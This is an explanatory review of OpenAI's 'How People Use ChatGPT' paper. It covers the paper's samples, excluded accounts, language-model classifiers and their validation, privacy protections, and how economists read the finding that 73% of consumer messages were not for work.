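# How OpenAI's "How People Use ChatGPT" paper measured use, and how its methods were received

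## What the paper set out to measure, and whose messages it counted

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and five colleagues, is a working paper on what people do with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economists' drafts, issued it in September 2025. The authors counted messages in OpenAI's records and had a language model sort a sample of them by purpose and topic, so that no person read them. The paper became known mainly for its finding that 73% of messages on consumer plans (individuals' Free, Plus and Pro accounts) had nothing to do with paid work in June 2025.

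Six of the seven authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation; the exception was David Deming, a Harvard economist. Cunningham (who has since moved to the AI evaluator METR), Carl Yan Shan and Kevin Wadman listed only OpenAI. Chatterji also listed Duke University's business school, Christopher Ong also listed Harvard, and Zoe Hitzig also listed the Harvard Society of Fellows. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics noted in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) that the tie to OpenAI gave the team privileged access to user data. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, and the authors offer their code on request. NBER circulates its working papers for comment without peer review.

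In "How People Use ChatGPT," Chatterji and colleagues set out to fill a gap in the evidence on chatbot use. Hundreds of millions of people had started using chatbots, but the public evidence on what they did with them came mostly from surveys. Chatterji and colleagues saw reasons to expect bias when people report their own use, and no survey had tracked the number or content of actual conversations. Two earlier papers had classified real chats, one by Handa and colleagues on Anthropic's chatbot Claude and one by Tomlinson and colleagues on Microsoft's Copilot. The main reason for a third was that ChatGPT had far more users, so its data should come closer to showing the average chatbot user.

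By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Writing was the most common use at work. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of all messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

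### One paper, several sample sizes

These results come from different datasets. The authors measured growth using total message volumes on consumer plans, which they could count without classifying anything. They estimated the shares, including the work share, from a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. To compare occupations and levels of education, they linked messages from a much smaller group, about 130,000 users, to employment data inside a data clean room, a secure environment that releases only results for groups.

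Press reports mixed up the samples, and OpenAI contributed to the confusion. Its announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, described an analysis of "1.5 million conversations". DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *What ChatGPT Users Want* that the researchers had taken 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reported more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025.

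Entrepreneur's version fits the rest of the evidence best. According to OpenAI's method note for its later Signals dataset, "How People Use ChatGPT" used one randomly chosen message from each sampled conversation, so a sample of 1.1 million conversations would yield about 1.1 million messages, not 1.58 million. The larger figure is also given for a period that ends a month later. It almost certainly counts the messages of the 130,000 users, around twelve each, and OpenAI's "1.5 million conversations" looks like the same number, rounded and mislabelled.

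Under the one-message rule, a two-message conversation has the same weight in the sample as a forty-message one, so the 73% is closer to a share of conversations than a share of messages. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* described it as 73% "of all conversations", which is arguably more exact. OpenAI samples messages directly for Signals, the usage dataset it has published since February 2026, and warns in its note that the change causes some variation in the reported shares.

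Both samples are large enough that random error is not a concern. If the 1.1 million conversations were spread evenly over fourteen months, each month would have nearly 80,000, and random error on a 27% work share would be about 0.3 percentage points either way. Any serious error must come from another source, and the most obvious candidate is the exclusion of some users' messages from sampling.

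### Whose messages are missing

The Indian Express gave the fullest list in *OpenAI study on ChatGPT usage trends* (2025). The authors left out:

- users under 18
- people using ChatGPT without logging in
- users who had deleted their accounts
- users whose accounts OpenAI had deactivated or banned
- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
- organisational accounts, meaning ChatGPT Enterprise, Business and Education

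"How People Use ChatGPT" gives no reasons for these exclusions, but some are easy to guess. People who refused to let OpenAI train on their chats might well object to having them studied too, and logged-out visitors have no account on which to record an age. The age limit probably doesn't exclude everyone it should, since OpenAI relies on self-reported age for the similar rule in Signals.

These omissions affect the work share in different directions. Excluding teenagers should raise it, because they have little paid work to ask about. Excluding logged-out visitors probably raises it too, if they mostly come for a quick question. Excluding users who opted out of training may well lower it, since a lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a Plus account has good reason to opt out. The size of these effects is unknown, as is whether they cancel out. Excluding minors also affects the measure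 of young people's use. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the scale of that use had surprised him, and the data already excluded minors.

Leaving out organisational accounts almost certainly made the paper understate work use. Nicole Kobie wrote in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* that excluding Enterprise, Business and Education subscriptions "will naturally skew the results". Kobie suggested that the figure for programming might be low because many professional programmers preferred dedicated tools such as GitHub Copilot or were on Enterprise accounts. OpenAI now acknowledges the limitation, warning that its *Signals individual data* (2026) "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". That dataset still covers only individuals' accounts, and it also omits Codex, the company's agent for coding and other multi-step tasks.

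### How far the missing accounts could move the work share

The size of the skew depends on two numbers: the work share on organisational accounts, and how many messages those accounts send. Suppose that 90% of organisational messages are for work. With *x* organisational messages for every 100 consumer messages, the combined work share is

(27 + 0.9*x*) / (100 + *x*).

Ten organisational messages per 100 consumer messages would bring the share to about 33%, and it would take about 58 per 100 to bring it to 50%. Excluding organisational messages could therefore have reversed the headline finding only if organisations were sending more than half as many messages as all consumers combined.

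The 90% is an assumption, but it can now be compared with an estimate for M365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot Microsoft sells alongside Word, Outlook and its other office software. In *AI in the Enterprise*, published in May 2026, Microsoft researchers Counts, Chen and colleagues estimated that 82% to 89% of the chatbot's use was for work and about 10% was personal. They called the contrast with ChatGPT's 27% work share stark. If organisational ChatGPT accounts had the same work share as Copilot Chat, it would take 59 to 72 organisational messages for every 100 consumer messages to bring the combined work share to 50%.

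Their design resembles OpenAI's in several respects. The researchers drew on about 5.5 million sessions, most of which they used to track changes in use from June to September 2025. For their main analysis of what users wanted, they took 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, again one per conversation, and gave the labelling model three other prompts from the same conversation as context. They used a further 105,000 conversations to identify work activities from the US Department of Labor's O\*NET list. The team worked in what Microsoft calls an "eyes-off" environment, where nobody could open the raw text, and released only totals that covered at least five users from five corporate customers. Informal exchange and entertainment made up a little over 2% of prompts.

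Two differences suggest that Microsoft's figure of 90% is on the high side for ChatGPT's organisational accounts. Copilot Chat sits next to people's documents and email, which probably draws in more work than a stand-alone chatbot would. Counts and colleagues also left out educational institutions, whereas the accounts missing from the ChatGPT paper include Education plans, and a student's essay is not paid work. A lower work share in the missing accounts would make the paper's headline finding even harder to reverse.

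The volume of organisational messages is harder to find, because OpenAI publishes the growth of its enterprise business as an index or a multiple, not as totals. At 18 billion consumer messages a week, ten organisational messages per 100 consumer messages would mean 1.8 billion a week. Bringing the combined work share to half would take 58 per 100, or over 10 billion a week. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. If that is one week's traffic for each organisation, as the construction of the sample implies, the average is about 9,900 messages a week. It would take about 180,000 organisations of that size to supply 1.8 billion messages, and about a million to bring the combined work share to half.

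This estimate is crude because it leaves out Business and Education accounts, and some of the weeks in the sample fall well after mid-2025. Still, it suggests that a correction of a few points is much more likely than one of twenty. ITPro was right about the direction of the skew, but the headline finding that most ChatGPT use is personal probably still holds.

Leaving out ChatGPT Enterprise could distort the paper's trend in work use more than its level. When an employer buys Enterprise and a worker stops using a personal account on the job, those work messages drop out of the consumer data. OpenAI reported in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) that weekly messages on Enterprise had grown roughly eightfold in a year, while work messages on consumer plans a little more than tripled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The periods do not match exactly, but work use seems to have grown faster on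 the Enterprise accounts that the paper excluded.

### What the figure cannot show about firms

Some reporters treated the work share as evidence about companies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* reported the fall to 27% alongside other research on firms' failure to earn a meaningful return on AI, and did not mention that organisational accounts were missing. The Indian Express took the 30% work share in OpenAI's announcement (a rounding of the same result) as a sign that enterprise adoption was still at an early stage, a few paragraphs after reporting that the study excluded Enterprise users. TechRadar's *How people use ChatGPT* described the paper as a study of how "individuals and organizations" use the product.

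The inference does not work because the sample includes only personal accounts. When a firm successfully adopts ChatGPT, its employees' messages move out of the data, so one would expect the consumer work share to fall if companies were buying ChatGPT in large numbers, but also if they had lost interest. A falling share also need not mean falling use, since 27% of 18 billion is still close to 5 billion work messages a week. And whether a company earns a return on AI depends on costs and output, which a count of messages does not measure.

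Measuring use by firms requires data from firms, and OpenAI has since published a good deal of it. *The state of enterprise AI* combined usage records with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. A regular series followed, beginning with *Introducing B2B Signals* and now called Enterprise Signals. The most detailed publication is *How Organizations Use AI*, the August 2026 paper that supplied the 1,764 organisations mentioned above. It opens by acknowledging that individuals' use of chatbots is fairly well documented but less is known about adoption by firms, a point relevant to the press reports.

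Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that listed American companies with ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for those without it. They used a classifier to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did technical digital work. This lends some support to Kobie's guess that the consumer figures miss technical users, although the categories differ too much from the earlier paper's to allow a direct comparison with its 4.2%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm.

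Neither this paper nor OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports what share of organisational messages is for work, so there is still no figure for ChatGPT to replace the assumed 90%. The researchers also could not compute adoption rates by occupation, because they knew many users' job titles but not how many people each firm employed in each job.

Messages are becoming a poorer measure of use, because one instruction to an agent can set off hours of work but still counts as one message, the same as a request for a recipe. Up to March 2026, ordinary chat produced the overwhelming majority of the text that OpenAI's models generated for enterprise customers. By June, according to OpenAI, its Codex agent produced 64% of that text, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

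## How messages were classified without anyone reading them

Suppose Dana, who runs a dental clinic, uses her ChatGPT Plus account to request an email following up on a late delivery of gloves. After making a few changes, she types "Shorter, and sign it Dana Reyes, Hillside Dental". OpenAI randomly selects that last message. Only software handles the text from then until the labels come out.

### From message to label

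A language model first removes personal details, including Dana's name and probably the clinic's. The system then detaches the message from her account before classifying it. OpenAI gives this order in *Download data and methodology*, the method page for the Signals dataset.

Without context, Dana's message could just as well be about a wedding invitation, so the classifiers also receive up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. OpenAI cuts each message at 5,000 characters, or around 800 words, to limit the variability that very long inputs cause. If this removes the end of a message, the classifiers may miss a request typed below a long pasted contract. They get no information about Dana's job or education, so they must infer from the conversation that she is at work.

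Each classifier is a written prompt that makes the model choose from a fixed set of answers. There are five:

- Work: whether the message is likely to be part of a job. Dana's should get a 1, for yes.
- Intent: "asking" for information or advice, "doing" (the user wants ChatGPT to produce something) or "expressing", which is neither. Dana's is "doing".
- Topic: one of 24 labels, which the authors merged into a few broad groups such as Writing.
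- Work activity: one of 332 activities from the O\*NET list, or "unclear". "Edit written materials or documents" is on the list and would suit Dana.
- Interaction quality: whether the user seems satisfied with the answer.

Deming told the Harvard Gazette that GPT-5 labelled nearly a million messages. For Signals, OpenAI names gpt-5-mini, a smaller version, as the classifier. Most messages to a chatbot are instructions, so the prompts for classifying work and intent include an instruction not to carry out anything in the transcript.

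The researchers then work with the labels. But the work-activity prompt, which OpenAI printed in full in the README for Signals, also makes the model write a sentence explaining its choice. In one of OpenAI's examples, that sentence mentions a cash flow analysis for the purchase of a company. Such a sentence reveals a good deal about the message, even after scrubbing, so the promise that researchers see only labels holds only if the explanation is removed before they get the data.

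In *What the Methodology Really Tells Us*, the blogger at Thoughtful Technologist praised the researchers for publishing their prompts and then tested some of them. The blogger invented a conversation that was all about work until a casual final message, and the work classifier returned a 0. The blogger concluded that a closing "thanks" gets a whole thread wrongly labelled as personal. That overstates the problem, because the researchers picked a message at random from each conversation, not the last one. If Dana had sent nine messages about gloves and then a "thanks", the "thanks" would have had a one in ten chance of being picked to represent the whole conversation.

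"How People Use ChatGPT" differs from Clio mainly in using fixed labels. Anthropic built Clio earlier to study conversations with Claude without people reading them, and Grounding Page, a reference site, names it as the model for the paper's procedure. Clio groups similar conversations first and then has a language model name the groups, so it can find uses that nobody thought to look for. The ChatGPT classifiers would put such a use under "other" or in the nearest category. But fixed labels keep the same meaning every month, which was necessary for measuring trends.

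### The data clean room

According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, an outside vendor held the employment data used to compare occupations, and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. They never had a file that showed any user's job title alongside that person's messages.

No published result covers fewer than 100 users. An average for one person is just that person's data, and an average for three offers little more privacy. In a group of 100, each user accounts for about a hundredth of the total, unless someone sends far more messages than the rest. The table that ranks work activities by occupation therefore has an X wherever a group was too small to report.

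A minimum group size is not enough protection by itself. Someone who could run any query could request the total for 101 dentists, then the total for the same group without Dana, and subtract to get Dana's figure. The defence is to require approval in advance, so that a reviewer can refuse the second query. This depends on the reviewer noticing the problem and gives no mathematical guarantee.

### Testing the classifiers on WildChat

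Because nobody on the team could read ChatGPT users' conversations to check the model's labels, Chatterji and colleagues tested the prompts on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to release them. People labelled 149 items, the model labelled the same ones, and the team compared the results using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

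Summaries of the paper tend to mix up agreement among the human labelers with agreement between the model and those labelers. Thoughtful Technologist reported that the labelers' kappa with each other was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. The 0.83 that summaries quote for the work classifier measures the model's agreement with the labelers. Listing the three numbers together makes the work label look far more reliable than the others, but part of the gap may come from the difference in what is being compared.

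Low agreement among people comes mostly from the categories. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether Dana's message is "edit or critique provided text" or "personal writing or communication", for which one of the prompt's examples is an apology email to a boss. That disagreement would do little harm, because both labels belong to Writing, and the paper's main results on topics use the broad groups. Disagreement between "how-to advice" and "specific information" matters more, because those labels fall in different groups.

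The interaction quality classifier is much less reliable than the other four. If people can barely agree on whether a user was satisfied, no model can do well by matching their labels, and trends in the paper's satisfaction measure deserve little weight. The Signals files have columns for the other four classifiers but not this one.

### Is 149 too few?

The precision of an error rate depends on how many items people checked, regardless of how many messages the model went on to label. Thoughtful Technologist called 149 conversations a tiny sample for validating labels on such a scale, but whether 149 is enough depends on the claim being made.

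If people and the model both labelled about 27% of the 149 test items as work, a kappa of 0.83 means that they disagreed on about ten items. In the worst case for the headline finding, all ten were work messages that the model missed. The same error in the real data would put the true work share at about 34%, still well short of half. For the true share to be 50%, the classifier would have to miss 46% of all work messages and never label a non-work message as work. A classifier that poor would probably have scored a kappa of about 0.65 on the test, whereas random error on the 0.83 would be roughly 0.1 either way.

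The trend holds up as well. Thoughtful Technologist suggested that the faster growth of personal use might come from bias in the classifier, but a constant bias cannot produce it. Let *p* be the true work share, *s* the fraction of work messages that the classifier catches, and *f* the fraction of personal messages that it wrongly labels as work. Then

measured share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*),

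and if *s* and *f* stay the same from one year to the next,

measured change = (*s* − *f*) × true change.

Since *s* − *f* cannot exceed 1, constant error rates make a trend look smaller than it is. The measured work share fell by 20 points in the year to June 2025, so with constant error rates the true fall would have been at least that large. Classification errors could have created the fall only if their rates changed, for instance because work messages became shorter and harder to recognise. That is possible, but the WildChat test does not measure whether it happened.

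A sample of 149 is too small to estimate the error rate for small topics, including the two whose shares surprised people. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, so a sample with the same mix would contain about six examples. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, so it would contain about three.

A stronger objection to WildChat is that it differs from ordinary ChatGPT use. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for making their conversations public. Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman of the Washington Post sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries, and the programmer Simon Willison listed the results in *What do people really ask chatbots?*: 21% creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework, 17% search and other inquiries, 15% work or business and 7% coding. Their categories differ from the paper's, but their 15% for work is well below the paper's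 27%. At that rate the test set would have held only about 22 work conversations, a small sample for judging how often the classifier misses work use.

People who know that strangers will read their chats presumably also leave out confidential work, such as client files and draft redundancy letters. WildChat is therefore a poor test of how well the classifier handles such work. For the reasons above, the classifier would have to misclassify a great deal of it to overturn the headline finding, but an error of several percentage points in the work share could easily go unnoticed.

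### What reading real messages would have added

The standard remedy is to have people label a random sample of the actual data and use it to correct the machine's total:

corrected share = model's share in the full sample + average of (human label − model label) in the messages people read.

If people and the model disagreed on about 7% of messages, as the kappa implies, having people read 1,000 actual ChatGPT messages would be enough to estimate the corrected work share to within about 1.6 percentage points. That estimate would not depend on how closely WildChat resembles ChatGPT. The researchers could also have read a few hundred messages from the start and end of the period to check whether the error rates had changed.

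Having people read 1,000 messages would intrude on privacy more than it might seem, because the readers would need the same context as the model. They might see up to 11,000 messages, some of them about illnesses, marriages and other people's business. Scrubbing removes names and phone numbers, but a distinctive story can identify someone without either. Researchers have found identifying details even in WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication.

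OpenAI could have asked a random group of users for permission to read a few of their conversations. Those who agreed would have differed from those who refused. WildChat has the same problem, but it would have been milder here because the volunteers would have been ordinary ChatGPT users. The authors' choice to read nothing seems defensible for the work share, where the result can tolerate considerable error. It is harder to defend for the finer topics, where conversations from a few hundred consenting users would have been a real improvement on just three conversations.

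### What OpenAI still holds

The design keeps the researchers from reading Dana's conversation, but the conversation stays on OpenAI's servers, and software processed its full text to scrub and label it. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a consultancy's guide from September 2026, says that conversations stay in an account until the user deletes them, and that deleted ones leave OpenAI's systems within 30 days unless a legal or security obligation applies. It also says that OpenAI can technically read conversations because they are not end-to-end encrypted.

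Harvard's ethics board approved the study, which is different from users consenting to it. Users could keep their messages out of the sample by opting out of model training. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* presents that opt-out as a way for users to control their data, but training is on by default for consumer plans, so messages from people who had never looked at the setting could be included in the research. Users had no obvious way to allow training while declining to take part in an economics study.

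Reviewers who discussed the paper's privacy measures mostly approved of them. Sex, Drugs and Economics called the authors very clear and detailed about these measures, and Thoughtful Technologist commended the approach to privacy despite disliking much of the classification. OpenAI's terms raise a more general worry. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, summarises OpenAI's privacy policy in its entry *Aggregate and De-Identified Data Use* as letting the company anonymise or aggregate personal data and then use or share the result for any purpose. ConductAtlas rates this as low in severity, but it means that the clean room and the minimum group size were precautions the researchers chose for this study, and a later project with the same data might use weaker ones.

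### What OpenAI Signals added

OpenAI Signals uses the same classifier prompts as the paper. OpenAI built version 1.0 from 1.8 million messages, 100,000 a month from July 2024 to December 2025. It weights each day's messages so that busy days count in proportion to their traffic, and says the effect is minor, with no weight above 1.5.

Publishing many tables from the same messages creates the same subtraction problem as in the clean room, but here no reviewer can refuse a query. OpenAI addresses this with differential privacy, adding random noise to each count before publication in an amount calculated to hide whether any one message was included. The strength of the protection depends mainly on a number called epsilon, with smaller values giving stronger protection. Version 1.0 uses an epsilon of 2.

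This limits what anyone can learn about a single message from the published tables. If somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's message is in the data, the tables can raise that chance to 88% at most, even if that person knows every other message in the sample. A starting chance of 1% could rise to about 7%. In general, the odds can change by a factor of no more than *e*², or about 7.4. The guarantee also has a very small allowance for failure, called delta, which OpenAI sets at one divided by the number of messages in the period.

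To decide how much noise to add, OpenAI first calculates how much one message could change the results. A message can fall into only one cell of each table, and it can affect at most 21 of the 24 sets of figures because some cover only India and others only the United States. Each message has a maximum weight of 1.5, so the largest combined effect is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87. OpenAI puts this number into a standard formula along with epsilon and delta. It then reduces the noise somewhat because the data are a sample and an outsider cannot know whether any given message is in it.

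Without that reduction, the formula gives noise of around 14 to 22 messages per count, depending on which total is used to set delta. This hardly matters for the work share, because 20 messages out of 100,000 is 0.02 percentage points, while ordinary sampling error is nearly 0.3 points. It could matter in the smallest tables, where a count of 200 messages about one topic in one American state might be off by a tenth from the noise alone. OpenAI warns users that the detailed series are less precise.

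The guarantee applies to each message rather than to each person. The README states this clearly, but the method page less precisely describes the noise as hiding the presence of "any single individual (or small group)". Dana may send hundreds of messages a month, and the guarantee weakens with each additional one in the sample. For two messages, the factor of 7.4 becomes about 55. In practice, her best protection is the small size of the sample. At the mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, a given message had about a 1 in 780,000 chance of selection, and a user who sent 1,000 messages in a month had about a 1 in 780 chance of appearing in the sample.

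OpenAI has updated the dataset several times since. The current release is Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, and OpenAI now shows figures for September 2026. The method page for version 3.0 no longer describes the privacy noise and refers readers to an attached data dictionary, so the epsilon of 2 can be cited only for version 1.0.

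## What counted as work, and how the finding was read

The prompt for classifying messages as work-related, which OpenAI printed in full with the Signals data, has a model judge whether the last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment" and answer 1 or 0. Its two examples are "rewrite this HR complaint", which is likely part of work, and "does ice reduce pimples?", which is not. It doesn't define work, allow a middle answer, or give guidance on school, volunteering or housework.

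Chatterji and colleagues say the label shows whether a message is "used for paid work", but the word "paid" does not appear in the prompt. This makes no difference for most messages, but it might for some common kinds.

### Hard cases

Coursework should get a 0, meaning not work. A school essay on the First World War is work in the everyday sense but not employment, and the separate prompt for intent lists work, school and personal life as three settings.

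This choice matters because requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of all messages. If the classifier labeled all of them non-work, counting them as work would raise the work share from 27% to about 37%. Michael Cameron, the economist who writes Sex, Drugs and Economics, pointed out that the tutoring figure misses students who have ChatGPT complete their assessments, since those requests are more likely to fall under Writing or Technical Help. Even so, work and study together would reach half of all messages only if coursework made up 23%, more than twice the tutoring figure.

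Later researchers have given schoolwork its own category. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares consumer ChatGPT conversations with jobs posted on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The researchers aimed to sample 5,556 conversations a month from January 2025 to June 2026, about 100,000 in all. They kept 36,896 after dropping schoolwork, conversations with no clear purpose, and those that matched none of Upwork's 64 kinds of task. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), a study of donated chats, also counts coursework separately.

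A job application is harder to classify because it relates to employment, but the applicant isn't doing a job. The HR example doesn't settle the question, since the prompt counts the complaint as work without specifying who is writing. An HR officer rewriting a complaint would be doing her job, but an employee complaining about her manager would not. A cover letter may therefore well be labeled 1, for work, too.

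Someone learning to code for a new career can send the same messages as a junior developer. The work label then depends on whether the learner has mentioned a course or a job in the last few messages.

The label for a question about care depends on whether the carer is paid. A woman who asks how to lift her father out of bed should get a 0 (not work), and a home-care aide who asks the same about a client should get a 1 (work). A freelancer's business errand can look like personal shopping, as when a photographer asks for a cheap courier to send a lens for repair.

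So the boundary produces errors in both directions: some cover letters count as work, and some freelancers' work counts as personal.

### The growth behind the falling share

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year in which both kinds of use grew fast. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reproduces the paper's estimates of daily messages:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
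|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Non-work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

People were sending half a billion more work messages a day at the end of the year than at the start. For the work share to stay at 47%, work messages would have had to grow eightfold, as non-work messages did, to about 1.7 billion a day.

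Technical Help, which includes programming and data analysis, fell from 18% of work messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Applied to the volumes in the table, those shares mean that technical messages at work still nearly doubled, from roughly 38 million a day to more than 70 million.

### Old users or new ones?

Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* offered two explanations for the shift toward non-work use. People might have started using ChatGPT for work and later found uses for it at home, or newer users might have differed from earlier ones. Tech.co supported the second explanation with data on users' first names, of which about 80% were typically masculine in early 2023 and 52% were typically feminine by June 2025.

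Chatterji and colleagues grouped users into cohorts by when they signed up and found that the work share fell mainly because use changed within cohorts. Changes within cohorts accounted for more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use. Newer cohorts do send a larger share of personal messages, but Cameron noted that the differences are fairly small and that most messages are personal in every cohort.

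The overall work share is an average of the cohorts' work shares, weighted by how many messages each cohort sends:

overall work share = sum over cohorts of (cohort's fraction of all messages × cohort's work share).

The overall share of messages sent for work can fall because cohorts change their habits or because newcomers, who use ChatGPT less for work, send a growing share of messages. Suppose that the people using ChatGPT in June 2024 sent 47% of their messages for work. A year later they send half of all messages, 30% of them for work, and newcomers send the other half, 24% of them for work. The overall share is now 27%. If the newcomers had behaved like the older users, it would have been 30%, so 17 points of the 20-point fall come from the older users and only three from the newcomers. These cohort figures are invented, but they show that a real difference between old and new users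 can explain only a small part of a trend.

Tech.co's first explanation therefore fits the evidence better, but a cohort's work share can change without any person's habits changing. If the heaviest work users in the 2023 cohort moved to an employer's Enterprise account or a rival chatbot, the cohort's work share would fall even if nobody who stayed had changed. The cohort comparison can't distinguish such departures from changes in habits because it doesn't follow the same people through the year.

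### Who sends the work messages

The 27% also averages over very different users. Among users who gave their age, those under 26 sent about 46% of the messages, and about 23% of their messages were for work. The work share rose with age. Cameron wondered whether younger people are more likely to state their age, which would make the 46% too high.

Work shares were much higher among the users whose messages the authors linked to employment and education records:

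| Group | Work share |
|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 37% |
| Bachelor's degree | 46% |
| Some graduate education | 48% |
| Non-professional occupations | 40% |
| Other professional occupations | 44% |
| Engineering and science | 48% |
| Management and business | 50% |
| Computer-related occupations | 57% |

Every group is well above 27%, partly because the linked data include earlier months, when the overall work share was higher. The linked users also all have a known job, whereas the main sample includes students, retired people and others with no paid work to ask about. For an employed professional with a personal account, an even split between work and other uses is probably a better guess than 27%.

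Adjusting for characteristics such as age and occupation shrinks the gaps between levels of education by about half. The gaps between occupations barely change after adjustment.

### An error rate of one in ten

Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of message. With *p* again as the true work share, the earlier formula for classification errors becomes

measured share = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

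A measured 47% implies a true share of 46%, and a measured 27% implies 21%, so the true fall would be 25 points instead of 20. The first figure barely changes because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out near an even split. At 27%, personal messages far outnumber work messages, so more of them are mislabeled as work than the reverse, and the measured share comes out too high.

For classifier error to explain the whole fall, the classifier would have to have become far worse at recognizing work messages. If the true share of work messages had stayed at 46% and the classifier had kept mislabeling 10% of non-work messages as work, a measured share of 27% in June 2025 would mean that it caught only 47% of work messages, down from 90% a year before. Even if it had caught only 57%, the true share would still have fallen by about ten points.

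Some work messages may well have become harder to recognise as people grew used to the chatbot and stopped explaining their requests. But this seems unlikely to have happened to a third or more of all work messages within a year.

### What economists made of the 73%

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute who disclosed doing some work with OpenAI, wrote in National Review that the 73% figure surprised him. He still expects AI to have a substantial effect on the labour market, partly through new occupations and partly because greater wealth will create demand for new goods and services. As a precedent, he says that about 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 had not been invented in 1940. His forecast is compatible with a low work share, because a count of today's messages does not show which occupations will appear later.

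Chatterji and colleagues wrote that most economic analysis of AI had looked at paid work, while the impact outside work was on "a similar scale and possibly larger". They classed non-work use as home production, the economists' term for unpaid but useful work such as cooking, childcare and filling in forms. OpenAI added in its announcement that measures such as GDP do not capture some of ChatGPT's value.

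The argument about GDP is sound but limited. If Dana pays an accountant $300 to do her personal tax return, GDP includes that payment. If she instead produces the same return herself with a free chatbot, she keeps the $300 and GDP doesn't count the work. Economists have long known that GDP omits unpaid work, and a tool that makes such work easier increases the amount omitted.

The inference from "non-work" to "home production" is weak because non-work messages also include leisure. In an article from Stanford's business school, the economist Michael Blank distinguishes home production, such as paying bills or arranging travel, from leisure, which people enjoy for its own sake. The work classifier labels both 0, so a message about a tax return and a request for a limerick both count towards the 73% of messages classed as non-work.

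Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tried to separate the two using browsing records from home devices in the United States between 2021 and 2024. They inferred why people opened ChatGPT from the websites they visited around the same time, and found that households used it mainly for productive tasks outside paid work. To help separate ChatGPT's effect from the habits of the people who choose to use it, they compared households whose browsing before its launch had left them more or less exposed to it. Adopting generative AI substantially increased leisure browsing but didn't change the time people spent on productive tasks online. Blank and colleagues interpret this as a gain in efficiency that frees up time.

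That supports the home-production reading better than anything in the ChatGPT paper itself. But the browsing data cover one country and stop in 2024, before the non-work share reached 73%, so they don't settle whether the reading holds at that level. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, a blog post presenting research on household browsing, uses OpenAI's figures to argue that policy debates focus too narrowly on firms and jobs. The complaint seems fair, although the number of personal messages is weak evidence of their value.

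Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) estimated the value of generative AI directly, using online choice experiments to measure how much money people would need to receive to give it up. The benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, substantially exceeds the estimated US revenue from generative AI. Frequency of use best predicted how much people valued the tools, followed by use at the workplace. So the minority of messages that are for work may account for a good part of the value people get from these tools.

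Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and prominent sceptic about AI's economic effects, said in WBHM's *Americans are using AI at fairly high rates* that the numbers in an earlier study by Deming and colleagues did not separate fundamentally productive uses from "occasional/frivolous" ones. The same objection applies to the ChatGPT paper's split between work and personal use, since an idle question typed at the office can count as work, while an hour spent comparing mortgages counts as personal.

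Cameron wrote that the paper gives broad answers about who uses ChatGPT and for what, but leaves open a list of questions about AI's economic impact that the economist Kevin Bryan had posed. In his view, answering them would require more detailed studies of particular industries and occupations.

### Is a yes-or-no label too crude?

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing use into work and non-work can hide how much of it is for getting tasks done. Someone who debugs code, drafts an email or prepares a job application wants a result, whether or not they are doing it for an employer.

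Chatterji and colleagues had a partial answer in their labels for intent. Overall, 49% of messages were labelled asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work messages, nearly 56% were doing, 35% asking and 9% expressing. This implies that between a quarter and a third of personal messages were also labelled doing. The range is wide because the two sets of figures cover different periods and the share of doing messages was falling over time.

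Combined with the daily volumes, this helps the paper's case about home production. A quarter of 1,911 million is nearly 480 million personal messages a day in which someone wanted ChatGPT to produce something, compared with about 400 million for work. By this crude count, people gave ChatGPT more tasks outside their jobs than in them. Some of the personal tasks were surely for fun, since pictures and short stories also count as "doing".

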